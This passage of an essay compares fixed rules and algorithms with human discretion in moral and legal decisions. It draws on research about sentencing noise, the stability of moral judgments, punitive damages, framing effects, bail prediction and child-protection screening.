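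The legal scholar Jacob Schuman finds something similar in American courts. The Federal Sentencing Guidelines attach sentences to specified facts, and Schuman argues that judges often depart from them to correct errors that come from deciding by rule. Kahneman was more critical of this discretion. He told Nesterak that noise returned to roughly its old level after the guidelines stopped binding judges in 2005, and that the judges were happier. Both may be partly right, and in principle we could test how far by comparing different judges' departures. These should occur in the same cases and in the same direction if judges are correcting the guidelines, but depend mostly on who is judging if they are following their own habits.

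Michael Lee, a judge of the Federal Court of Australia, draws on a different part of the *Ethics*, where Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from scientific knowledge and technical skill. Lee (2026) argues in *All the Right Notes* that some decisions about what ought to be done have no mechanical answer, and that the law is full of them. Calling conduct dishonest or a response proportionate already involves evaluating it. This seems right, but it supports less discretion than it might appear to. In the 1941 study of schizophrenic patients, the staff's ratings were also impressionistic, yet a fixed scale combined them better than the psychiatrists did. A court could likewise have a person judge whether the defendant acted dishonestly, then apply a rule to determine what follows.

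### Particularism

Some modern philosophers go further than Aristotle and doubt that morality rests on principles at all, a view called moral particularism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) credits Jonathan Dancy with its most radical form.

W. D. Ross listed moral duties but left people to work out which duty takes priority in a conflict. He still thought that each duty always counts in the same direction. If an act would repay a kindness, that is always a point in its favour, even when something else outweighs it. Dancy denies this too. He holds that a fact which counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all, a thesis known as holism about reasons. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny is a reason to make it over dinner, but may be a reason to keep quiet at a funeral.

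Suppose a judge thinks drunkenness should take two months off the sentence for a fight outside a bar, because it suggests the offender didn't plan the fight. She thinks it should add six months for dangerous driving, because driving drunk is much of what the offender did wrong. A sentencing formula that gives drunkenness a single weight can't reproduce both views. If the two crimes are equally common, the best single weight is the average, an extra two months, which lengthens the brawler's sentence when the judge would have shortened it.

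A programmer could easily fix this with a formula that subtracts two months for drunkenness and adds eight when drunkenness and driving occur together. The drunk driver would then get six extra months and the brawler two fewer. Holism by itself is therefore an argument only against rules that are too simple.

Particularists reply that the list of such corrections never ends. If the drunk driver was taking a badly injured child to hospital, the six months should be reduced or dropped. But if a sober neighbour had offered to drive, some of that time should be restored. One version of particularism grants that a principle lies behind every moral truth, but denies that any finite set of principles could cover them all. If that is right, any rule short enough to write down will eventually give the wrong answer in some case.

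This is a good argument against expecting a perfect rule, but three things limit its force as an argument for discretion. First, holism is a claim about what is possible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, holism is consistent with some considerations counting the same way in every case that ever arises. A transplant centre makes a narrow range of decisions, and within that range a long wait may always count in a patient's favour.

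Philosophers also distinguish two uses of moral principles, as standards and as guides. A standard explains what makes an act right, while a guide helps people act rightly. In the encyclopedia's analogy, "buy low and sell high" explains what success on the stock market is but is useless as advice, and "have a diversified portfolio" is a better guide. Particularists mostly argue about standards. Even if Dancy is right that no list of principles explains why criminal sentences are just, a tired judge might still sentence more justly by following a sentencing table.

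Finally, particularism gives no special authority to officials. David McNaughton, a philosopher who developed the view alongside Dancy, thought one of its advantages was that it explains why we might distrust the idea of a moral expert. But if nobody is a moral expert, it is unclear why a defendant should trust the judge assigned to the case.

The argument does show that a rule's mistakes may be large and systematic. When a fact the rule leaves out changes the meaning of the facts it includes, a fixed rule will treat the person wrongly every time.

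### Schauer's defence of rules

Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, defended rules while accepting that they give bad results in some cases. He argued that a rule, unlike a rule of thumb, gives officials a reason to follow it even where it serves its purpose badly. In *Rule-based decision-making in the development of legal institutions in political environments*, a lecture at The Hague, Schauer (2005) used the example of the speed limit on the motorway between Rome and Naples, which is meant to keep people safe. The limit is 120 kilometres an hour, but a skilled driver in a well-maintained car could safely do 140 on an empty road on a clear Sunday morning. The police will still fine him, and they are applying the rule correctly.

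Schauer defends rules by arguing that critics compare them with the wrong alternative. Critics compare a rule's bad results with what a wise official would have done, when the real alternative is whoever holds the job. In the 1991 article, Schauer observes that officials who may set a rule aside whenever it seems unjust or silly will sometimes be wrong about whether it is. An unjust result is therefore not enough to show that officials should be free to depart from the rule. He asks whether it could be immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand cases to one that makes ten.

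Discretion can do worse than the rule because officials who want to change only its six bad results, and keep the 994 correct ones, have to find the six. Suppose they correct five of them but also wrongly depart from the rule in 1% of the cases it got right. They would then make about ten new mistakes and leave one old one, for a total of about eleven. To do better than the rule, they would have to depart wrongly in fewer than five of the 994 cases, or about one in two hundred. When a rule is nearly always right, even careful people will make many of their exceptions in cases it got right.

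With a cruder rule, the same officials would prevent far more mistakes than they cause. If the rule is wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000, and the officials correct five-sixths of those but wrongly depart from the rule in 1% of the rest, the number of mistakes falls from 100 to about 26. Schauer also accepts that one should multiply the frequency of each kind of mistake by the harm it does. If each of the six mistakes in the first example were ten times as bad as a wrongful departure, following the rule would cause 60 units of harm, while letting the officials depart from it would cause only 20. Schauer's argument therefore doesn't show that rules are better. In the lecture, he says that the question can't be answered without knowing the context.

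Schauer thinks officials will tend to depart from rules too often because people overestimate their own judgment, and he cites the research on expert and statistical predictions of dangerousness as an example. An official who knows this about herself might sensibly decide in advance not to consider exceptions at all. In a later article about how judges make law, Schauer suggests that concrete cases may mislead judges more than they inform them, because a judge who concentrates on one striking dispute can lose sight of the ordinary cases that the resulting rule will cover. He gives no figures for how often officials wrongly depart from rules, but researchers can test this by keeping the law the same and varying how sympathetic a party is.

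Schauer also asks who should get the discretion. Suppose a police officer wants to tap a suspect's phone without the required court order. She may be right that the tap would prevent serious crimes and do no harm, but many people who would like judges to correct unjust rules would still not want her to have that power. It is also easy to favour discretion while picturing a judge who shares one's values, and Schauer asks supporters of flexible judging when they would urge it on Antonin Scalia, then a conservative justice of the US Supreme Court.

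Schauer himself describes American law as a compromise in which judges follow the rule unless they have a very strong reason not to. Under this approach, a judge would let the guide dog into the restaurant but accept many results that are only slightly wrong. But she can't know whether she has a strong reason without looking into the whole case, and once she does, the rule no longer protects her from her own judgment. Schauer tentatively suggests that she take a quick look and go no further unless something is too obvious to miss. Psychologists would have to test whether people can stop there.

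### When disagreement may not be error

The other main argument for discretion drops the assumption, shared by both sides so far, that there is a right verdict to find. *Signal failure* (2021), Prospect's review of *Noise*, points out that the book's pictures of biased and noisy shooting all include a bullseye, and asks what would count as a good shot without one. Sentencing may have no bullseye. Judges have no formula for weighing rehabilitation against deterrence, and those whom Clancy and colleagues surveyed often named different goals for the same case. If the goals are all respectable, it isn't obvious that any of those judges made a mistake.

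Defenders of this argument can agree that twenty years for stealing a sandwich is wrong, and claim only that many crimes have a range of reasonable sentences, none better than another. How much consistency adds to accuracy then depends on the width of that range. In the earlier panel, half the judges would give a defendant 56 months and half would give 68. If every sentence from 54 to 70 months is reasonable, none of the judges is in error, and a rule that always gives 65 months makes no sentence more correct. If the reasonable range is only 58 to 66 months, every judge is two months outside it and the rule is within it. But only a very permissive view of punishment would make both three years and twenty years reasonable for the first defendant in the 1974 experiment.

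In a passage quoted at Econlib, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein define noise in an organisation as "unwanted" variability, so reasonable disagreement that people are happy to keep does not count as noise. Kahneman told Nesterak that nobody wants all film reviewers to agree, and that the concept applies mainly where an organisation wants to speak with one voice.

This protects the definition, but measuring how much verdicts vary then cannot show how much of the variation is noise. Someone must first decide which variation is unwanted, and in moral matters that is a moral decision of the kind Chang pointed to. The decision is easier for an insurance company, which is pricing its own risks. Executives at the one Kahneman studied expected their underwriters' prices for the same case to differ by about 10%, found that they differed by about 55%, and could fairly object. Even there, people can disagree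 about how much variation is too much. A letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Understanding Noise in Human Judgments* calls a 10% difference tolerable and complains that Kahneman seems to want everyone to reach roughly the same decision.

It is less clear whose wishes count in criminal courts. Kahneman observed that judges measure justice by their own sense of it, so many would say that the differences between judges are wanted. Legislatures often disagree. Parliament set up the Sentencing Council for England and Wales in 2010 partly to make sentences more consistent. Yet in the Judiciary of England and Wales speech *Without fear or favour*, which describes the council's work, a senior judge still calls sentencing "an art, not a science". Parliament has decided that some of the variation is unwanted, but people can still disagree about the rest.

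### Which kinds of noise the argument protects

The argument from reasonable disagreement justifies some pattern noise, including the severity of the judge who has spent twenty years thinking about fraud. But it doesn't justify the severity of a judge who is hard on burglars only because one once broke into his house, which is also pattern noise and just as stable. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases from sentencing data, because in both a judge treats one type of crime more harshly than other judges do.

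Level noise falls in between. Some judges are severe in all kinds of cases because they believe punishments in general are too light, which is a moral position. Others may have got used to the sentences in the courthouse where they started.

The argument justifies hardly any occasion noise. If a judge would give the same defendant three years on Monday and five on Wednesday, her values can't explain the difference, because they were the same on both days. She may have changed her mind for a reason, though, as four of the people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed did while explaining their choices. Or she may regard three and five years as equally good, in which case neither sentence is a mistake, but making her choose the same one each time would lose nothing.

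A court could use algorithms and still respect every judge's moral outlook by building a separate model of each judge that advises only that judge. The judges would keep their different views of punishment, while most of the effects of mood and tiredness would be removed. Someone who objects to consistent rules only because reasonable people disagree would have little reason to resist this. A particularist would still have reason to object, because a judge's model might overlook a fact that matters in a particular case, such as an injured child in the back seat.

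### The view from the dock

Suppose two brothers rob a shop together, play equal parts and have identical records. Different judges sentence them, one to three years and the other to five, both within the reasonable range. The second brother's judge can give good reasons for five years, but they all apply equally to the first brother. Only the assignment of judges explains the two extra years, and that isn't a reason to keep anyone in prison. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* says we want sentences to reflect the crime and not the judge who happens to hear the case.

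His complaint is about equal treatment, and it doesn't depend on there being a true sentence that one of the judges missed.

A defender of discretion can answer that uniformity has its own risks. To give both brothers the same sentence, someone has to pick one reasonable view of punishment and impose it on every judge and defendant. If that view turns out to be bad, everybody suffers from it, whereas a mixture of judges would have spared some of them. The review in Prospect similarly argues about insurance prices that when some errors are much worse than others, a spread of judgments may be less harmful than agreement on the wrong one. But this is little comfort to the second brother, because nobody chose the two-year gap. If a legislature had fixed the sentence at four years, he could at least have been told who chose it and why, and voters could change it.

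The brothers' case supports consistency more than it supports algorithms, since a panel of judges or a binding guideline would also narrow the gap.

### A decider who can answer for the verdict

Some objections to machine judges would stand even if the machines were consistent and accurate. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports a 2026 newspaper article by Jonathan Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court. He calls judging "an inherently human business", says that AI lacks a judge's ability to empathise, and predicts that people will accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found experimentally that people see human judges as fairer, but this seems to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether the judge understood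 the litigant's perspective. Some of the resistance Sumption predicts might therefore fade if people came to think that machines were more accurate.

The law professor Thomas Smith makes an argument that doesn't depend on public opinion. In an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), he considers a machine whose advice is reliably better than an official's own judgment. He argues that the person whose case the official decides still has a claim to a decision by an answerable office. In his view, a judge may use the machine's analysis but must adopt it as her own, not merely sign it. If the machine is better, honouring that claim may mean accepting some wrong verdicts that the machine would have avoided.

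Senior judges disagree about whether people can give up this protection. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who heads the civil courts in England and Wales, said in a lecture published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026) that machines should not make judicial decisions without the parties' fully informed consent. Lee replies that some parts of judging by an arm of the state must stay human whatever the parties want. But he would let an AI system draw up the chronology of a complex case, and would require any party who departs from it to explain why. Smith's abstract includes a warning about such arrangements, because a system that prepares the record can determine, before any judge has exercised judgment, which questions come up.

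### Where the two sides part

Defenders of rules and defenders of discretion disagree mainly about these questions:

- How much do people's moral verdicts vary, and how much of that variation would they disown?
- Do rules still beat people when the decision is about someone's liberty or a child's safety?
- How can anyone measure the accuracy of a moral verdict without an agreed right answer?
- When people may make exceptions to a rule, do they make them in the right cases?
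- Are language models consistent enough to count as rules at all?
- Is it fairer to treat everyone by one imperfect rule than to let the verdict depend on the judge?

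## How inconsistent people's moral judgments are

The sentencing experiments could not separate judges' settled views from their passing moods. Psychologists have measured occasion noise in moral judgment directly by giving the same person the same case more than once, but mostly with members of the public rather than judges.

### The same person on different days

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all British, about six dilemmas in which someone could save five lives by causing one death. People answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it". About a week later they answered again, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise. Almost half of the answers changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from favouring the act to opposing it or the reverse. These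 reversals averaged 3.6 points on the scale. Slightly more than half of the participants reversed at least one answer.

Choosing between two patients is closer to a decision an algorithm might take over. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had 52 people compare imaginary kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled. People made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time on the three pairs where nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three that divided people. Only five of the 52 chose the same patient every time in all six pairs.

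Haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. On the divisive pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. They also had to confirm each choice in a pop-up, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

*Moral Change or Noise?* repeated the design with many more people. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart. People who dropped out or failed the attention checks were probably less careful than the rest, so the results may understate how inconsistent the public's moral judgments are.

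Each session contained 60 comparisons, with eight facts about each patient: dependent children, years of life gained, years on the waiting list, expected working hours, drinking, past crimes, obesity and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. For example, patient A would gain 15 years of life and patient B only 10, but B did better on everything else. In the next two, two facts favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the hardest two, four facts favoured each patient.

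On average, 6% to 20% of a person's answers to a repeated comparison differed from their usual answer, depending on the comparison. People were most consistent on the two easiest comparisons. Even choosing at random would produce a rate well below 50%, because a person's usual answer is whichever patient they chose more often. Someone who completed three sessions saw each repeated comparison six times, so random choices would differ from their usual answer only about 34% of the time. For someone who completed all five sessions, the figure would be about 38%. A rate of 20% is therefore more than halfway to random choice.

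### Changing one's mind

Some of these people may have changed their minds for a reason, as four of the participants Keswani and colleagues interviewed did. A designer should keep these changes and remove only the effects of tiredness or mood.

*Moral Change or Noise?* tries to tell the two apart by looking at how people's answers vary. The researchers fitted a formula to each person's 60 choices in each session. They then checked how often the formulas from different sessions picked the same patient in 10,000 random comparisons, allowing for agreement by chance. If a person's answers to the repeated comparisons vary but the formula stays the same, the person probably has a fixed policy and applies it unevenly. If the formula shifts, the person may have adopted a new policy. The researchers divided people at the median on each measure:

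| | Formula steady | Formula shifting |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers steady** | 147 people | 49 people |
| **Answers varying** | 55 people | 153 people |

The groups were split at medians, so their sizes don't measure how many people are unstable in absolute terms. The 55 people with steady formulas and varying answers best fit the description of noise. The 153 whose answers and formulas both changed are harder to interpret. They answered faster than the 55, which suggests less thought, but they may have been working out what they believed. Even people with steady answers tended to rely increasingly on the one fact they considered most important, which could reflect fatigue or a view becoming clearer with practice. The researchers conclude that they can't tell from choices alone why someone changed, and that future studies should also ask people for their reasons.

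Formulas can also shift because 60 choices are too few to estimate them precisely. Boerstler and colleagues simulated respondents who always followed one fixed rule, and formulas fitted to their separate sessions still disagreed 11% of the time, compared with 17% for real people. More than half of the apparent change in people's policies could therefore be estimation error.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for reasoned changes in three other ways, and found little sign of them:

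- A reasoned change should last. They brought 241 people back for a third round, and those who had reversed an answer between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing again.
- Reflective people should change more often. Tests of open-mindedness, enjoyment of thinking and resistance to tempting wrong answers predicted reversals weakly or not at all.
- People should remember changing their minds. Only 16% reported doing so after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them, and the people who both said this and reversed an answer accounted for under a fifth of the reversals.

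None of these tests is decisive, since a person can have a good reason and forget it. Together, they suggest that most of the variation in people's answers to these dilemmas was noise. However, the participants earned about a dollar a round for judging hypothetical deaths, and might have been more consistent if they had been deciding about a real patient.

Boerstler and colleagues also used each person's choices to estimate a score for how highly that person ranked each patient in a pair. On the divisive pairs, occasion noise was greatest when the two scores were close. A typical lapse is therefore a small mistake by the chooser's own standards, because she ranks the patient she passes over only slightly higher than the one she picks, though that patient still misses out on a kidney. An algorithm that removed this noise would make the allocation less arbitrary, but might hardly improve it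 by the standards of the people whose values it follows.

### Different people, same case

We can also use the kidney data to roughly compare how often people disagree with themselves and with each other. On Boerstler and colleagues' three divisive pairs, two answers from different people would differ 40% to 50% of the time. Based on the published averages and spreads, two answers from the same person would differ about 20% of the time. So around two-fifths of the disagreement on these pairs is occasion noise, and the rest comes from settled differences between people. The researchers picked these hard choices because people disagreed about them, and the proportions may be quite different for other choices.

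For professionals, the best evidence of stable differences between individuals comes from judges who sentenced the same hypothetical offenders. Austin and Williams (1977), in *A Survey of Judges' Responses to Simulated Legal Cases*, gave 47 judges the same five minor cases. For one burglary, the recommended sentences ranged from thirty days in jail with a $100 fine to five years in prison. In *Noise*, Kahneman and colleagues reanalyzed the answers of the 208 federal judges who had sentenced sixteen hypothetical robbers and fraudsters. The average prison term was 7.0 years, and two judges chosen at random would differ by an average of 3.8 years over the same offender.

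Judges in these experiments saw no defendant and heard no lawyers, but asylum decisions suggest that real hearings don't produce more agreement. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 US immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, Colombians had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another.

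Each applicant's claim was different, but clerks generally assigned cases to judges without regard to their merits, so over many cases each judge should have received a similar mix of strong and weak claims. If so, at least 83 of every 100 Colombian applicants would have won before one of the two Miami judges and lost before the other. It would be exactly 83 if the generous judge accepted everyone the strict judge did, and more otherwise.

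These two judges are an extreme pair. However, comparing grant rates can also miss noise, because it detects only differences in average generosity. Two judges who each accept half of all applicants would look consistent even if they accepted opposite halves. To detect this pattern noise, researchers would have to give the judges the same files, as they did in the sentencing experiments.

### Shared outrage, erratic awards

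People may also agree about how bad an act was and still reach very different verdicts, because they have to express their judgment as a number. Sunstein, Kahneman and the decision researcher David Schkade studied this in *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997). Punitive damages are money that American juries can order a defendant to pay as punishment, on top of compensation for the victim. The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each read ten short accounts of a customer injured by a company's product, and assumed that the customer had already received $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and a second rated how severely it deserved punishment, both from 0 to 6. A third group set punitive damages in dollars.

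The accounts came in 28 versions, which varied the size of the company and, in some cases, the harm to the customer. To imitate juries, the researchers drew twelve answers at random for each version and took the median as the verdict. They then drew new juries for all 28 versions and checked how well the first set of verdicts predicted the second. The correlation was 0.87 for outrage ratings and 0.89 for punishment ratings, but only 0.42 for dollar awards. For the version with the highest average punishment rating, 95% of the simulated juries' awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million.

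When judging punishment, men and women, rich and poor, and black, white and Hispanic respondents ranked the 28 versions almost identically, although women were slightly harsher overall.

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) trace the scatter to the dollar scale in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, the technical account of the experiment. The 0-to-6 scales had a description at each end, but a dollar scale starts at zero and has no upper limit. Psychologists find the same problem when they ask people to rate the loudness of sounds with any number they like. One listener calls a sound 10 and another calls it 200. When they hear a second sound that seems two and a half times as loud to both of them, the first says 25 and the second says 500. They agree about how the sounds compare, but each chose a different starting number. This is called "scaling without a modulus", where a modulus is a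 number that the experimenter assigns to one sound as a standard. Jurors who have never punished a company likewise have no standard case to start from.

If this explanation is right, a court could remove much of the noise without changing anyone's moral views. Sunstein and colleagues tested one method on their own data. The simulated juries still made the moral judgment by rating punishment from 0 to 6, but a formula fitted to the whole sample's answers converted each rating into dollars. In the typical case, juries that chose dollars directly missed the whole sample's median award by more than twice as much as the converted ratings did. In one case, the conversion reduced the average error from about $913,000 to $402,000.

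Individuals agree less about outrage than the correlations suggest, because each simulated verdict combined twelve people. By a standard formula for the effect of pooling, a correlation of 0.89 between groups of twelve implies one of about 0.4 between two individuals. For dollars, the correlation between individuals would be roughly 0.1. Groups of twelve agree closely on which companies behaved worst, but a single judge's ranking would be much less reliable. The cases all involved injuries from products, and Sunstein and colleagues accept that people might agree less about sexual harassment or racial discrimination. Exxon paid for the study while it was appealing a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The researchers state that the company had no responsibility for the analysis.

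Real jurors also talk to each other, but this may not improve their judgments. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes a later experiment in which about 3,000 people gave private answers and then deliberated in juries of six. Juries whose members had favored harsh punishment usually ended up harsher than their median member, while those whose members had favored little punishment ended up more lenient. Nearly all dollar awards rose, and in 27% of cases the jury's award was at least as high as the highest sum any member had named beforehand. Discussion therefore biased judgments in a predictable direction without giving jurors a way to convert a given level of outrage into a dollar amount.

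Sunstein (2025), in *Noisy Law*, suggests that the same problem may affect other legal numbers, such as fines for pollution and damages for libel or pain and suffering. A scale of years in prison has no obvious meaning either, and a judge may start from whatever was normal in the courthouse where she learned the job. Some of the spread in the sentencing experiments could therefore come from judges who agree about how serious the crimes are but choose different sentence lengths.

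Differences in how judges use the scale can't explain all of the disagreement. A judge who only used a longer scale would give longer sentences in every case, but most judges were harsh in some cases and mild in others. Often they disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all. People also disagreed about asylum decisions and kidney choices, which involve no scale of amounts. Still, the form of a question can affect which of two acts people judge more moral. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues report six studies with 719 participants in which this judgment could depend on whether people evaluated the two acts together and on how they gave their answers.

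### Wording, disgust and hungry judges

The evidence that people's moral verdicts vary is much stronger than the evidence that a bad smell or a missed lunch changes them, though popular accounts of human inconsistency often give these more striking examples.

The best-supported inconsistency is the effect of wording. In a problem by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a deadly disease threatens 600 people, and respondents choose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When told that the programme would save 200 people, 72% preferred it, but only 22% did when told that 400 would die. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments of this type, with 49,564 participants. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations in experiments that showed different people different wordings.

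That average is probably too high, since journals prefer positive results. Small experiments with weak effects were missing from the published record, and suspiciously many results were only just statistically significant. McDonald and colleagues added 93 estimated results to stand in for the missing experiments and got an effect of 0.22. In a yes-or-no choice, an effect of 0.50 shifts the share in favour from roughly 39% to 61%, and an effect of 0.22 shifts it from 45% to 55%. The correction is a guess, but wording does seem to have some effect.

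It is less clear how far this applies beyond the disease problem, because about 85% of the pooled results came from that problem or variations on it. Critics also argue that the two wordings are not equivalent, since "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will. Most of the experiments gave each person only one wording. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that such designs can't accurately measure how far framing moves people's judgments. They tested the same people under both wordings instead.

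Wording adds noise only when it varies from case to case, for example when one probation officer writes that a defendant has a 70% chance of staying out of trouble and another writes that he has a 30% chance of reoffending. If every judge reads the same slanted description, their verdicts all shift the same way, which is bias.

*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review published on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that people's answers to some dilemmas probably depend on which dilemma came before, mainly when the case is a close call. It also finds no good evidence that feeling clean changes people's moral judgments.

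There is also little evidence that disgust makes people's moral judgments harsher. Experimenters have tried to produce this effect with foul smells, unpleasant film clips and bitter drinks. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) pooled 50 published and unpublished studies and found an average effect size of 0.11, which fell to −0.01 after they corrected for publication bias. They add that because many of the experiments were flawed, even the uncorrected figure is an upper bound.

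The best-known example from real courts is *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges, who took two food breaks a day. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after the break. If hunger or tiredness caused the drop, a prisoner's chance of parole depended heavily on when his case was heard.

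But the cases were not heard in random order. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions*, reported that the boards tried to finish the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation.

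Glöckner (2016), in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited*, found another possible cause of the decline. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average, compared with five for refusals. If a judge avoids starting cases that look long just before lunch, the last cases of the session will mostly be short ones, which are mostly refusals, even if hunger has no effect. Glöckner's simulations showed that this kind of planning could produce a good part of the decline. The judges may still have grown harsher as they tired, but these data can't show by how much, and the full drop from 65% to zero is not a credible estimate of that effect.

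The doubts about hunger and disgust don't undermine the kidney studies' evidence for occasion noise, which came from asking people the same question again and didn't depend on why their answers changed. These studies establish occasion noise among members of the public facing close calls, and show that it nearly disappears when the choice is easy. How large it is among judges is still mostly a guess. Differences between judges, both in general severity and in how they treat particular cases, are much better established because they appear among experienced professionals who read identical files. Defenders of algorithms would therefore do better to cite the Miami immigration court than the hungry judge study, though judges are also most likely to defend this kind of variation.

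## Rules against people in bail and child protection

Bail and child protection decisions come closer to a direct test of rules against people than sentencing or kidney allocation do, because they rest partly on forecasts that researchers can check. A defendant released before trial either comes back to court or doesn't, and a child whose case a social worker decides not to investigate may later turn up in hospital with an injury. When judges disagree about a sentence, no later event shows which of them was right. Bail and child protection decisions are still moral ones, since a mistake can jail an unconvicted person or leave a child in danger.

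### Bail in New York

Judges in New York City decide whether to jail a defendant until trial by predicting whether the defendant would fail to appear in court (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*) trained a machine-learning program on past cases to make the same prediction, then simulated what would have happened if the program had chosen whom to jail. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

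The headline "crime" figures mostly measure missed court dates, the outcome the program predicted. However, every category of crime fell in the simulations, including violent crime, and the gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from consistency and how much from weighing the facts better than judges do.

### The missing outcomes

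Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, and a simulation like this has to account for that. Suppose twenty defendants have identical records. The judge releases the ten who came to court with a parent or an employer and jails the ten who came alone. One of the ten released defendants misses his court date. A program that uses only the records will estimate that people like this miss court 10% of the time. It would release all twenty and predict that two will miss court. But if five of the jailed defendants would have missed court, the real number is six. The program looks more accurate than the judge only because the data don't include the five missed court dates the judge prevented.

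Kleinberg and colleagues got around much of this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, who see similar defendants because the courts assign cases more or less at random. In an invented example, two judges each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 135 miss court, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 104 miss court. The program picks the 100 people it rates as riskiest among the lenient judge's 900, and 45 of those 100 missed court. If the lenient judge had jailed those 100, 800 people would have been free and 90 would have missed court, which is 14 fewer than under the strict judge. The calculation uses only the outcomes of people whom a judge released.

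The method can only make a lenient judge stricter, so it can't test whether the program would be right to free someone whom even lenient judges jail. To simulate replacing the judges completely, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate outcomes for those people from released defendants with similar records, so the figures of 24.7% and 41.9% are less certain than the comparison between judges.

### A trial with a real judge

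The simulation also assumes that the program decides, but in practice courts mostly give risk scores to judges, who are free to ignore them. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) tested this arrangement in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chooses between releasing an arrested person on a signature and requiring cash bail. The score came from the Public Safety Assessment, a points system based on age and nine facts about criminal history. A second formula turned the points into a recommendation for or against cash bail. In 1,891 cases, the researchers randomly assigned whether the judge saw the recommendation.

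Random assignment lets researchers compare errors without knowing every outcome. With 1,000 cases in each group, about the same number of people in each would behave well if released. If 600 people are released and behave well when the judge lacks the score, and 620 when she has it, then giving her the score spared about 20 well-behaved people cash bail, although nobody can identify them.

In the interim data, seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's accuracy. Following the recommendations in every case would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. A language model of the time also did worse than the judge.

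This result and the New York one don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies compared different things. Kleinberg and colleagues held the number of people in jail fixed, so the program could outperform judges only by ranking defendants better. In Dane County, the recommendation also depended on how much misbehaviour the county was willing to tolerate. In the cases where the judge didn't see the recommendation, it favoured cash bail about 36% of the time, while the judge required cash 25% of the time. Only 5% of the people in the study went on to commit a new violent crime. A rule that demands cash from more than a third of them will make many mistakes of this kind even if it ranks them very well. The trial is therefore good evidence against adopting that recommendation, but weaker evidence that the judge predicted better than the score. It also involved a single judge, who may have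 been unusually good.

### Screening calls about children

American child protection agencies respond to about four million calls a year and can't visit every family. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which calls to investigate. The teams had access to a tool that scored, from 1 to 20, how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, 15 meant 14% and 20 meant 48%. The tool used the family's history with the agency but had no information about the new call.

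Between November 2020 and March 2022, a trial covering 4,681 children randomized which households' scores the team could see. Teams didn't have to look at the score or follow it, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. Grimon and Mills then tracked the children through statewide hospital records, which the agency had no part in creating. They built an index of harm from six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, such as injuries, drug exposure and avoidable emergencies.

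Children did better when the team could see the score. The harm index was 0.05 standard deviations lower, and hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower, at about 13 per hundred children instead of about 17. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in twenty for the index and one time in fifteen for injuries. Grimon and Mills had registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how they combined them. They found no clear change in how often people reported the same children again or the agency took them into care. For 11% of the children in the group with access, the score was temporarily unavailable when the team looked for it. These children did no better than the control group, which supports the idea that seeing the score helped the others.

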